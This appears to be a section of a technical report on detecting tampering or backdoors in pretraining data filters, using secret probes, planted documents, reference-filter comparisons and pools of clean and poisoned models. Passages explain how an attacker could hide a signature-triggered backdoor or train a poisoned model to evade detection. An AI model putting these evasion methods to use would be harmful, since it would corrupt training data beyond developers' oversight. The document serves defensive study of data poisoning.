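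Random testing is impractical against a simpler version of the construction, which uses a fixed check in place of signatures. An ordinary input passes the check with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, where the attacker chooses *n*. If *n* is 100, a tester would need about 10³⁰ random inputs to expect one that passes. FineWeb, by comparison, has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ documents.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the tampering stays hidden from someone who looks inside the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, and a developer who found it could use it to pick out the attacker's documents, since checking a signature needs only the public key. They did prove white-box undetectability for two simple kinds of network, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. The proofs assume that certain problems in cryptography and statistics are hard. Training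 also adjusts only the last layer of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but the proofs don't cover it because the embedding underneath comes from earlier training and is not random.

Further training may not remove the tampering either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same outputs but ordinary training steps leave it unchanged. Instead of detection, the paper suggests averaging a classifier's output over many slightly altered copies of each input. This cancels a secret change to the input that is small compared with the alterations, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make a larger change.

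The theorem fits marked classes much better than natural ones. An undetectable alteration must apply only to inputs that are vanishingly rare in ordinary data, or accuracy tests would reveal it. Pages that carry a valid signature meet that condition, since none exist until somebody with the key makes one. The pages about obscure software are not rare enough. A tester who has the honest filter for comparison and thinks to check the program needs only a few of its pages to see the difference. A tester who doesn't think of the program could draw documents at random and would find a changed decision after about a million draws on average, which is tedious but feasible.

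Because only someone with the key can sign a page, the method suits getting the attacker's own documents through a data filter. It can't make the filter drop other people's pages unless the attacker can edit them. The proof also doesn't address whether a signature would survive the cleaning that a pipeline applies to web text.

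## Testing the filter with documents from chosen classes

A developer can also test the filter itself with probes. A *probe* is a document, or a question for the trained model, that the developer chooses to test how one class is treated. To test the filter, the developer picks a class, collects documents that an untampered filter would treat predictably, runs the suspect filter on them, and compares the share it keeps with the share expected from an untampered one.

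### How many documents a test needs

In the running example, one document in 500,000 is about the obscure software. A developer who draws documents at random needs about 1.5 million of them for a 95% chance of drawing at least one about the software. Even then, the developer learns little from one document, because the honest filter drops half of the documents about the software.

Suppose the developer suspects this program, collects ten pages about it, and sees the filter drop all ten. The untampered filter would drop all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

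A filter that keeps a share *k* of a class drops *n* independent documents from that class in a row with probability (1 − *k*)ⁿ. The table gives the number of drops in a row that would justify an alarm. The middle column is for one suspected class and uses a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The last column is for a developer who suspects no particular class and screens 10,000 of them, so it divides the usual 5% threshold by 10,000.

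| Honest keep rate in the class | Documents, one suspected class | Documents per class, 10,000 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 18 |
| 10% | 66 | 116 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,215 |

At a keep rate of 50%, screening 10,000 topics takes 180,000 documents. The *Gaperon* team ran its classifier over 6.5 billion documents in roughly 2,800 GPU hours. At that speed, the screening would take about five GPU minutes, while ablation runs by Penedo and colleagues took over 1,100 GPU hours each on average. Even a million topics, at 25 documents each, would take only about 11 GPU hours. Collecting the documents would take more work than screening them.

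The table assumes that the documents are independent. Ten pages from one website share a layout and perhaps an author, so an untampered filter might drop all ten for the same reason. Taking each page from a different site reduces this problem.

The developer also needs the right keep rate for each topic. If the honest filter keeps 20% of the pages on a topic, not the assumed 50%, it drops ten in a row 11% of the time. If 500 of the 10,000 topics are like this, flagging every topic with 18 drops in a row would raise about nine false alarms, which the developer can recheck with more pages.

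Requiring an unbroken run of drops can also miss tampering. An altered filter that still keeps 10% of the class would drop 18 documents in a row only 15% of the time. With 40 documents per topic, the developer could instead raise an alarm whenever the filter keeps six or fewer. An unaltered filter with a keep rate of 50% would trigger this alarm about four times in a million, and the altered filter would trigger it 90% of the time.

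### What an honest filter would keep

Untampered filters remove some classes of documents far more often than others, so each class needs its own expected removal rate. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) grouped 10.3 million websites by what their owners wrote on their "about" pages, then ran ten published filters on another page from each site. One set of hand-written rules, from the language model Gopher, removed 19% of the pages from law sites and 47% of those from women's fashion sites. The fashion pages often consisted of product names and specifications, which probably accompanied pictures.

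Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, found that much of a quality filter's benefit can come from its preference for certain topics and formats. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained a model on unfiltered pages mixed in the same proportions that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces. This model achieved up to 84% of the filter's gain.

The closest precedent for testing filters on a chosen class of documents is *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), a study of dialect. It ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts in African American Language, a variety of English, and on an equal number in White Mainstream English. A separate classifier had sorted the texts. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. The two groups also differed in length, with averages of 510 and 785,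 which may explain part of the gap.

The same study counted such texts in finished datasets. They made up about 0.03% of a FineWeb sample but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. If those counts are comparable, the untampered educational filter kept roughly 0.3% of these texts, about one-thirtieth of its average rate. A developer would need to test thousands of such texts to notice if someone altered the filter to drop all of them.

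Testers can get a higher and more certain pass rate by having people, or an independent language model, score the probes first and using only those that ought to pass. In Hugging Face's test, the FineWeb-Edu classifier kept 62% of the pages that Llama's ratings would have kept. If that rate holds for the class, 8 drops in a row would be enough for one suspected topic, and 13 for each topic when testing 10,000. A second filter can also supply the expected decisions, as the next section explains.

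To test whether a filter wrongly admits a class of documents, the developer needs examples that an honest filter almost always drops. The crafted texts in *Winter Soldier* are a good example. If an honest filter keeps 1% of such texts, it would keep three in a row only once in a million tries. Toxic pages are a worse choice for testing a quality filter, because an honest one may well keep them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters trained to recognise high-quality text keep most toxic content.

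A developer who has no good estimate of the expected rate can use matched pairs. The idea comes from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors. The cases cover 29 functions, such as recognising a slur or a threat, and every harmless case is a hateful one with a small change. Two BERT models correctly classified only 12 or 13% of negated statements, such as sentences saying that no member of a group deserves to die. An overall accuracy score would not have isolated that weakness.

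To test a data filter, the developer could take a manual for the program they suspect is being targeted and replace the program's name with that of a similar one. An untampered filter should give the two versions nearly the same score. If the filter consistently drops only the version with the original name, the name is affecting the decision. The test would miss tampering triggered by something other than the name.

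### When the class is too broad

Probes work only if most of them belong to the target class. Suppose the developer suspects "software" in general, and 1% of the software pages in the sample are about the obscure program. The altered filter drops those and treats the others normally, so its keep rate on the sample falls from 50% to 49.5%. By the same method as for an ablation, the number of documents needed to detect the change is

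*n* = 2.8² × *k*(1 − *k*) / (change)²

which comes to about 78,000. The number grows with the square of the dilution. If the program accounts for 10% of the sample, 784 documents are enough. If it accounts for 0.1%, the developer needs 7.8 million. With a correction for 10,000 topics, the 1% case needs about 290,000 documents per topic.

A larger sample isn't enough, because the developer also has to know the honest keep rate to well within half a point. Keep rates normally vary between classes by far more than that, as the gap between law and fashion pages indicates.

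Wettig and colleagues use 24 topics and 24 formats, which give 576 combinations and are good for noticing broad changes. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, an average combination would hold about 17 million, and dropping the software pages would move that combination's keep rate by about 0.06 points. Wettig and colleagues kept the list short so that people could understand it, but a developer looking for narrow tampering needs a much finer one.

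Sorting errors also dilute a class. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check a sample of the texts that their classifier had labeled as that dialect. Among the texts classified with the most confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the sampled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. If 23% of a developer's probes belonged to the target class, the keep rate would fall from 50% to 38.5% under the altered filter, and detecting that drop would take about 150 documents. It is therefore worth reading the probes before using them.

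### Planted documents

Running a classifier on a separate set of probes tests only the classifier. To test the rest of the pipeline too, the developer can insert probes, called *planted documents*, into the raw corpus and look for them in the finished training set. A planted document may be missing because it failed the classifier, matched a line on a blocklist or was discarded as a near-duplicate, so the pipeline needs to log the reason for each removal.

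The Gaperon team's experiment is a good design for the scoring part of the test, although the team was looking for leaked benchmark questions, not tampering. Four classifiers ranked 35 planted benchmark documents among about 100,000 web pages, and the team recorded each document's percentile under each classifier. Each planted document contained one question, its answer choices and its solution. Fifteen came from MMLU, three from each of five subjects such as anatomy and computer security. Ten came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ten from a set of very hard science questions.

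The DCLM classifier placed all 25 MMLU and GSM8K documents in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked benchmark documents consistently high, while the team's own classifier did not noticeably favour them. The team attributes the differences to each classifier's training examples. The DCLM classifier learned to recognise synthetic instructions and popular explanations from a web forum, which look a lot like solved exam questions. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from ratings of educational value.

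Ranking a document against the surrounding pages gives more information than a decision to keep or drop it, and lets the developer compare classifiers that use different scales. To test for tampering, the developer would replace the benchmark questions with documents from the chosen classes. The three results differ a lot even though nobody had altered the classifiers, so a surprising rank is suspicious only if the classifier's known purpose and training data can't explain it.

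Some planted documents need to be removed from the finished training set before training starts. Benchmark questions would inflate the model's scores, and the model could reveal private probes by repeating them.

### Asking the trained model instead

A developer can also train a model on the filtered data and question it about each topic. This tests everything that happened to the data, including steps the developer didn't think to check. Based on the earlier ablation arithmetic, about 28 questions about the obscure software could reveal a 35-point loss.

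An ablation requires a training run and only shows what the model learned. A small model may know too little about the software to answer questions about it, whichever filter was used, and a large one may have learned the facts from other pages. Testing the filter directly avoids both problems because each decision is visible immediately.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of FineWeb-Edu that a classifier ranked as most medical, then trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Counting right answers reveals little about models this small, so they used a more sensitive measure, the model's loss, which is higher when the text of the correct answer is less probable under the model. Their largest filtered model's loss was 1.27 higher than an unfiltered model's on medical questions and 0.03 higher on general ones. The filter removed a huge subject, so the result doesn't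 tell us how well the measure would work if only a few thousand pages were removed.

The test documents could contain invented facts. Because these facts appear nowhere else, a model could learn them only if the filter kept the documents. The *Gaperon* team added 130 entries about made-up people, events and relationships to its training data to study memorisation later.

### Choosing the classes

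Since probes test only the classes on the list, the developer should start with classes whose removal or admission would benefit somebody. Banerjee and Aarne mention that an attacker might want a model to write insecure code or to view the attacker favourably. An attacker who wanted insecure code might make the filter drop pages that explain a particular security flaw, while one who wanted a better reputation might make it drop news reports critical of them.

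The developer alone won't think of every motive for tampering. Before writing *HateCheck*, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate about what moderation software gets wrong. Many of the employees had been targets of online hate themselves. Software maintainers, journalists and doctors could similarly name pages in their fields that somebody might want to suppress.

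Automatically generated lists of classes can extend the search to less obvious targets. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. Testing each of the larger sites as a separate class would take 19 documents per site if the honest keep rate were 50%. A class can also consist of the pages that mention a particular name. *What Are They Filtering Out?* reports the percentage of named-entity mentions that each filtering method removes. A developer could compare the number of pages that mention a product before and after filtering, without collecting probes by hand.

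It also matters which documents are easiest to misclassify. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks that add a few altered images to a classifier's training set so that it mislabels one chosen test image. They trained 100 clean models for 40 rounds each and recorded how often each test image was labeled correctly during training. Images that the clean models had often mislabeled were much easier to attack. For pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 images mislabeled most often and 47% of the time on the 50 mislabeled least often.

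One proposed defense is to check the least stable items first, for example by inspecting them by hand or comparing several models' decisions. This requires no knowledge of the attack. For a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, it would mean retraining the last layer many times on trusted ratings, which takes little compute, and listing the topics whose pages keep crossing the threshold from one retraining to the next.

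The evidence for this advice is mixed. In a random sample of 200 plane images, stability had a correlation of only −0.14 with one attack's success and −0.51 with another's. It did not consistently predict success on a harder dataset with 200 categories, probably because the models had too few examples of each category to train well. The study also leaves out attacks that use a trigger, and nobody seems to have tried the method on data filters.

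Pages that score near the threshold are the easiest to flip, but they make the worst probes because an untampered filter's decisions on them are close to random. Pages that clearly deserve to pass make better probes, but an attack that affects only borderline pages wouldn't change the filter's decisions on them. A developer can use both kinds, with more borderline pages than clear ones.

### Keeping probes independent and secret

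The developer must choose the probes without using the suspect filter. If the developer takes software pages from the finished training set, the filter has already kept them all, so the keep rate will be 100% whether or not anyone has tampered with the filter. The same mistake is harder to spot when the developer uses the filter's scores to pick "good" examples from a class, because any page that a tampered filter wrongly scores low never becomes a probe.

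Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their study. They used the same classifier to choose the medical pages to remove and to sort the test pages into medical and general ones, so the two sets "may share blind spots". If the classifier misses a kind of medical page, pages of that kind stay in the training data and also count as general text in the test. They therefore added outside sources such as PubMed, a collection of medical papers. A developer can do the same by searching for pages by name or taking them from a site's index. A topic classifier is also suitable if it doesn't share an embedding model with the filter, since altering a shared one could affect both.

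Probes also need to be secret. An attacker who knew which 18 software pages the developer would test could make the altered filter handle those pages as the original would and still drop over 99.9% of the class.

Even a secret test set becomes less useful over time, because its pages may leak or someone may, without bad intent, adjust the filter until it passes. Experience with *HateCheck* suggests that this can happen quickly. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) trained hate speech detectors in several rounds, and the detectors from later rounds did much better on *HateCheck*. But the team warned that some of its training examples exploited the same weaknesses as the test cases, which might make the test "not truly independent".

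New test cases can also give different results for the same function. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used a language model to write new cases for the functions in *HateCheck*. A detector was less accurate on the new cases in 13 functions and less accurate on the old ones in 8. In three functions the gap was as much as 30%. A filter that passes one set of probes for a topic might fail another, so drawing new pages for every test makes the result more reliable and harder to predict.

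### Marks that topic probes miss

A filter altered to treat documents with a particular mark differently can pass every test that uses ordinary pages on the topic, because those pages don't carry the mark. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, similarly explains that accuracy monitoring misses triggers because ordinary inputs don't contain them.

The developer can search for marks as Kurita and colleagues proposed, by adding words to pages that the filter normally keeps. Testing each word in a 30,000-word vocabulary on one page takes seconds. Testing all 450 million pairs of words would take about 190 GPU hours at the speed of the *Gaperon* classifier. Three-word combinations would take nearly 2 million GPU hours, assuming the position of the words doesn't matter. Adding odd words can also lower an untampered filter's score, so the developer would have to sort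 out many false alarms.

Testing every plausible single word is worthwhile because an attacker may have chosen a simple mark. But if the mark works like a digital signature, the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues implies that no feasible search of this kind would find it.

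## Comparing the filter with a trusted reference

Probes cover only the classes and marks that a developer has thought of. Running a second filter on the same documents can reveal a class that nobody suspected. The developer picks a *reference filter*, which they trust more than the suspect filter, and records every *disagreement*, meaning a document that one filter keeps and the other drops.

Both filters may keep a document, both may drop it, or only one may keep it. If tampering makes the suspect filter drop a class of documents, there will be more documents that only the reference keeps. If tampering makes it admit a class, there will be more that only the suspect keeps. The developer groups the documents by subject, website or some other feature and looks for groups with unusually many disagreements of one kind.

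The comparison can reveal tampering only if the corpus contains documents from the target class. If an attacker has prepared a filter to admit marked pages but hasn't published any yet, the tampering won't make the two filters' decisions differ. For the suspect filter, it is best to use the decisions the real pipeline made, so that the comparison also covers the threshold and surrounding code.

### Three kinds of reference

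A *verified copy* is the same filter file, checked against a trusted checksum and run on a separate machine. It should make the same decisions as the suspect filter, except on a few documents whose scores are so close to the threshold that rounding differences between machines can change the result. If the suspect filter drops 10,000 software pages that the copy keeps, the developer can see the difference without statistics. But the comparison misses any alteration made before the publisher released the file, because the copy contains it too.

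A *rebuilt filter* is made by repeating the original recipe. In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper on an NVIDIA dataset, Su, Kong and colleagues report doing this twice for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. They had two other language models rate the same 460,000 pages and fitted a linear layer on top of the same embedding model. Filters rebuilt this way would not contain a change to the published linear layer or to Llama's original ratings, but they would contain a change to the embedding model.

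An *independent filter* comes from a different team and has different training data and a different design. The DCLM classifier is an obvious candidate for checking the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The two have almost nothing in common, so they are unlikely to share any tampering, but they also often disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering.

| Reference | Honest disagreement | Tampering it would share |
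| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified copy | Close to zero | Anything done before the publisher released the file |
| Rebuilt filter | Probably several percent of documents | Changes to the ratings, embedding model or training code that it reuses |
| Independent filter | Roughly 16% in one comparison | Changes to a component that both teams happened to use |

### How often untampered filters disagree

Researchers call the share of examples on which two versions of a model disagree *predictive churn*. Accuracy limits it only loosely. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of examples. The FineWeb-Edu classifier disagreed with Llama's ratings on about 5% of test pages. Two rebuilt versions that each agreed with those ratings as often as the original could therefore disagree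 with each other on anywhere from 0% to about 11% of the pages.

Nobody seems to have measured and published how often two rebuilds of the same data filter disagree. The closest figures come from BERT-type models trained repeatedly on language tasks with only the seed changed. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites a disagreement rate of about 8% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) found that pairs of models agreed on over 90% of ordinary test examples in all but one task, and that agreement was one or two points lower if the models also came from different pretraining runs. On deliberately misleading sentence pairs, agreement was 88% for models from the same pretraining run and 82% for models from different runs.

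In Su and colleagues' results, the original classifier rated 8% of the tokens in 13 web snapshots as high quality, and a rebuilt version trained on ratings from NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B model rated 14% that way. The two must disagree on at least 6% of the tokens. Yet language models trained on the two selections had average benchmark scores of 59.0 and 58.0, so average scores are a poor measure of how similar two selections are.

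Su and colleagues compared two independent filters, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, by counting the documents in one snapshot that at least one of them rated as high quality. Both classifiers chose 10.1% of these documents, only FineWeb-Edu chose 35.4%, and only DCLM chose 54.4%. If the filters selected about 8% and 11% of all documents in the snapshot, matching their shares of tokens in the 13 snapshots, they disagreed on roughly 16% of the documents, and their overlap was only about twice what unrelated filters would produce by chance.

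This disagreement reflects different ideas of quality. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, found that training on FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on tests of school knowledge, while training on DCLM did better on two tests of everyday reasoning. The team mixed the two datasets.

### Why the total hides the change

Suppose that a developer rebuilds the filter in the running example. The rebuilt filter and the honest original disagree on 5% of documents, half in each direction, and the same rate applies to the 20,000 software pages. The altered filter then changes the counts as follows:

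| | Corpus, honest filter | Corpus, altered filter | Software pages, honest filter | Software pages, altered filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep | 750,000,000 | 749,990,500 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Only the reference keeps | 250,000,000 | 250,009,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Only the suspect keeps | 250,000,000 | 249,999,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Both drop | 8,750,000,000 | 8,750,000,500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

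The altered filter changes 10,000 decisions. Of these, 9,500 create new disagreements and 500 remove old ones, so the total rises from 500,000,000 to 500,009,000, or from 5% to 5.00009%. No developer knows an untampered filter's rate that precisely, since the choice of seeds alone can move it by a percentage point or more.

McNemar's test compares the two disagreement cells and doesn't require knowing the honest rate. Without tampering, the cells should be about equal. With the altered filter they differ by 10,000, which looks like chance because it is less than half the standard error of about 22,400.

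The tampering is easier to see when the developer looks at where the filter and the reference disagree. Suppose the developer sorts the corpus into 500,000 clusters of 20,000 documents, and one cluster consists of exactly the software pages. In an ordinary cluster, the reference keeps an average of 500 documents that the filter drops, with a standard deviation of 22. In the software cluster, it keeps 10,000 such documents, which is 430 standard deviations above the average.

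Clusters will rarely match a target class so neatly. Suppose software pages make up 1% of a cluster, or 200 of its 20,000 documents. The reference then keeps about 595 documents that the filter removes, which is 4.3 standard deviations above the average. An excess at least that large happens by chance in about one in 117,000 clusters, so a corpus of half a million clusters would have about four such clusters without any tampering. If all 20,000 software pages were spread over 100 clusters like the first one, about 50 of them would have an excess that large. The developer might notice the extra clusters but would have to read many documents to learn what they had in common.

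For this kind of search, the developer can use a *scan statistic*, which is the largest excess found in any of the groups examined. The developer compares it with the largest excess that chance would produce somewhere among that many groups. Epidemiologists use this method to look for local outbreaks of disease. With 500,000 separate clusters, the largest chance excess stays below about 5.2 standard deviations 95% of the time. The altered filter would reach that level in a cluster with about 240 software pages, or 1.2% of the documents. If the groups overlap or vary in size, the developer can estimate the chance level by repeatedly shuffling the disagreements at random among the documents and recording the largest excess each time.

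McNemar's test also works within a cluster, though it is less sensitive. In the 1% cluster, 595 documents are kept only by the reference and 495 only by the suspect. The difference is 3.0 standard errors, and about 600 untampered clusters would show one at least that large by chance. The test's advantage is that it does not single out clusters where both filters are erratic, because their disagreements go equally in both directions.

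That advantage disappears if one filter is stricter than the other. McNemar's test on Su and colleagues' counts of documents chosen by only one classifier gives a difference of almost 700 standard errors, though nobody had tampered with either filter. A developer using an independent reference should compare each cluster's imbalance with the imbalance across the whole corpus.

### Uneven disagreement

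These calculations assume honest disagreement is equally common everywhere, and it isn't. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that retrained image classifiers disagreed more often on images they misclassified than on ones they got right. Data filters probably also disagree more often on the kinds of page they judge badly.

For web text, the best evidence comes from *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), which used ten classifiers to score 3 million pages from about 530,000 hosts (roughly, websites). Depending on the classifier, differences between hosts accounted for 43 to 62% of the variation in scores. Pages from the same site therefore tend to get similar scores, and disagreements between the filter and the reference probably cluster by site as well, though the paper did not measure that. If they cluster as strongly as the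 scores do and a typical site contributes five pages to a cluster, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 1.7, and the excess of 4.3 standard deviations shrinks to 2.5. More than 3,000 untampered clusters would then look at least as suspicious.

Language causes larger differences. The median DCLM score was 0.29 for non-English hosts and 0.0005 for English ones, while an NVIDIA quality classifier scored English hosts higher. A developer who used one filter to check the other would find many disagreements on any group of French or German sites that the language filter had missed.

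If honest disagreement varies between clusters, tampering is harder to detect, especially when the targeted class is a small share of its cluster. Suppose the honest rate for the "only the reference" cell averages 2.5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between clusters. A cluster made up entirely of software pages would still be 47 standard deviations above the average. A cluster with 1% software pages would be only about half a standard deviation above it, because those pages raise its rate by less than half a point. The class would now have to make up about 11% of its cluster to exceed 5.2 standard deviations.

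Bigger clusters don't solve the problem. If a cluster of 2 million documents contained all 20,000 software pages, its disagreement rate would rise only from 2.5% to just under 3%. That excess would be 43 standard deviations if disagreement were spread evenly, but it is well within the ordinary variation. The developer needs clusters narrow enough for the class to dominate, and should try several ways of grouping the documents, such as by website, by topic and by the product names they mention.

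The developer can measure ordinary variation by rebuilding the filter several times and comparing the rebuilt versions. A group of pages deserves attention if the rebuilt versions agree about it and only the suspect filter differs. If the rebuilt versions also disagree with each other, the suspect's decisions there are weak evidence of tampering. A steadier reference also helps. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that *bagging*, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions, consistently reduced disagreement between retrained models. Ensembles of models that differed only in their random seeds did not do so consistently.

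### A pool of clean and poisoned models

Berta and colleagues developed the idea of using several references into a full detection method for image classifiers. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer, orders a classifier from a company that trains models for clients, and checks whether the company has planted a semantic backdoor, which responds to unusual but natural inputs. The authority supplies the training data and the recipe, so it can train its own versions on machines it trusts. It can't demand a model identical to its own, because training runs on parallel hardware are hard to reproduce exactly, and a dishonest company could use that leeway to hide a backdoor.

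Berta and colleagues built a pool of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models for each task. The clean models differed only in their random seeds. For each poisoned model, the researchers chose one class and added unrelated images to that class's training examples. For one model, they labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary images and, when trained in the usual way, assigned about 90% of the planted kind of image to the chosen class.

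To test a suspect model, the method feeds the same images to the suspect and to every clean model in the pool, then measures the distance between the suspect's raw outputs and each clean model's. The suspect's score is the median of these distances. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method classifies the suspect as poisoned. The threshold is the value that best separates the pool's clean models from its poisoned ones.

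The researchers tested each of the 28 models against the rest of the pool and measured success with Youden's J. This is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus one, so guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. A J of 0.86 means that the method classified 26 of the 28 models correctly. They tried five kinds of test input on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs:

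| Test inputs | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test images altered to mislead the model | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Images generated from the suspect model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
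| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Adversarial training makes a model more stable by training it on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The authority can require it because it writes the training recipe. The generated images are ones that the suspect model confidently puts in a class although they look unlike that class. For the model that mistook fruit for horses, the generated images resembled fruit.

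Ordinary test images worked surprisingly well, given that they were unrelated to the planted class. The poisoning had slightly changed the models' outputs on everything. If the same holds for text, a developer could compare the raw scores of a suspect filter with those of clean rebuilt filters on ordinary web pages, and might detect tampering without having any pages from the target class. But the researchers planted a lot of images. For the CIFAR-10 models, they took them from CIFAR-100, where a group of categories has 2,500 training images, compared with 50,000 in all of CIFAR-10. If an attacker added a few hundred pages to the 460,000 used to train a data filter, the side effects would probably be much fainter.

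Berta and colleagues also tested a company that knows the detection method. The company first trains a clean model, then trains a poisoned version starting from the clean model's weights, with a penalty whenever the poisoned version's outputs on ordinary images differ from the clean model's. This made ordinary test images much less useful for detection. The trial used 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of which were trained this way. With 28 models in the authority's pool, J was 0.39 for ordinary test images and 0.68 for generated images. With 180 models, it was 0.48 and 0.72. The best result corresponds to 43 correct decisions out of 50, which is useful but would also mean some false accusations. The strongest penalty also made the backdoor harder to activate.

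The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the best choice of inputs varied between datasets. On a dataset of face photographs, the generated images were nearly useless, with a J of 0.07, while training images reached 0.71. Generating test inputs would be harder for text, since a program can adjust an image's pixels gradually but has to replace whole words. The method can also flag a company that merely trained for fewer rounds than agreed.

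Berta and colleagues estimate that their method takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model. This would matter less for a filter like FineWeb-Edu's, because the developer could refit its last layer dozens of times with little compute, using both clean and deliberately altered ratings. But the developer can't build the pool if the publisher's rated pages are private.

### Comparing weights and activations

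A developer who has the files can also compare the filters' internals. In FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the embedding model was frozen during training, so its weights should exactly match the copy released by the embedding model's publisher. Any difference not caused by converting the file to another number format needs an explanation.

The linear layer has fewer than a thousand weights, and the developer can compare them with those of a rebuilt version. Fitting a linear layer to fixed inputs has essentially one best solution, so two untampered fits to the same ratings should end up with similar weights if both run long enough. In a network trained end to end, two untampered versions can have very different weights and still behave alike.

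Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared weights after poisoned fine-tuning. They trained language models on patient notes paired with harmful advice, such as discouraging vaccination or recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. GPT-4o recommended a Covid-19 vaccine in 99.5% of test cases after fine-tuning on clean answers and in 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned answers.

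The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned and examined the added weights. The largest values in the added weight matrices tended to be bigger when more of the data was poisoned. Shrinking these values towards the normal range weakened the attack in some tasks, at best cutting its success rate from 100% to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that, without a baseline, nobody can tell whether one model's weights are unusually large. A developer would need a clean model with the same architecture and recipe. The poisoned runs also changed at least half of the training data, whereas targeted tampering might change less than 1% of it.

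The medical benchmarks showed only weak signs of the poisoning. Yang and colleagues describe the differences between clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o as negligible, and most were within the noise. But the model that discouraged vaccination scored 3.7 points lower on one medical test, a drop of nearly four standard errors.

Comparing a model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text) before and after a change can reveal what the change was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

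They translated these average differences into words with an existing technique and found that 20 to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. They then asked a language-model agent to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from these results. The agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39% of cases with 50 questions.

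For data filters, the most important result is how easily the traces faded. The traces came from training on examples that all shared one theme. Adding one unrelated text for every ten narrow examples reduced them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer identified the purpose on average. Adding unrelated texts sometimes also weakened the behaviour that the researchers had trained. If an attacker trained a finished filter further on pages about one program, this comparison might well reveal the subject. If the attacker slipped the same pages into 460,000 ordinary ones before training, the traces would probably be too faint to read. Part of the method would also need adapting for a BERT-type filter, because it doesn't write text.

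### Why trust the reference, and what it costs

No reference filter is trustworthy in itself, but comparing against one is useful because tampering would have to affect both filters in the same way to go undetected. An attacker who can change one file on one server usually can't also change a filter that another team built and stored elsewhere. The protection depends on what the two filters have in common, and filters that look independent may share a component. Su and colleagues' two classifiers come from NVIDIA and the FineWeb-Edu classifier comes from Hugging Face, but all three use the same embedding model. Sabolčec and colleagues trained their multilingual filter using scores from the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, so it would be a poor reference for checking either.

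A disagreement between the two filters doesn't show which one someone altered. Checking which of them a third filter agrees with can help, and so can reading some of the pages.

A team with enough compute to filter a whole corpus can also run a reference on it. At the speeds reported by the *Gaperon* team and by Liu and colleagues, a classifier would score 10 billion documents in about 4,300 or 1,900 GPU hours, as much compute as two to four of Penedo and colleagues' average ablation runs. Ostendorff used an imitation of the FineWeb-Edu classifier that needs less compute, built with fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier, and describes its accuracy as comparable. On a different task, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that BERT-type classifiers were clearly more accurate than fastText, but much slower.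 A fast reference will probably disagree with an untampered filter more often than a slow one would.

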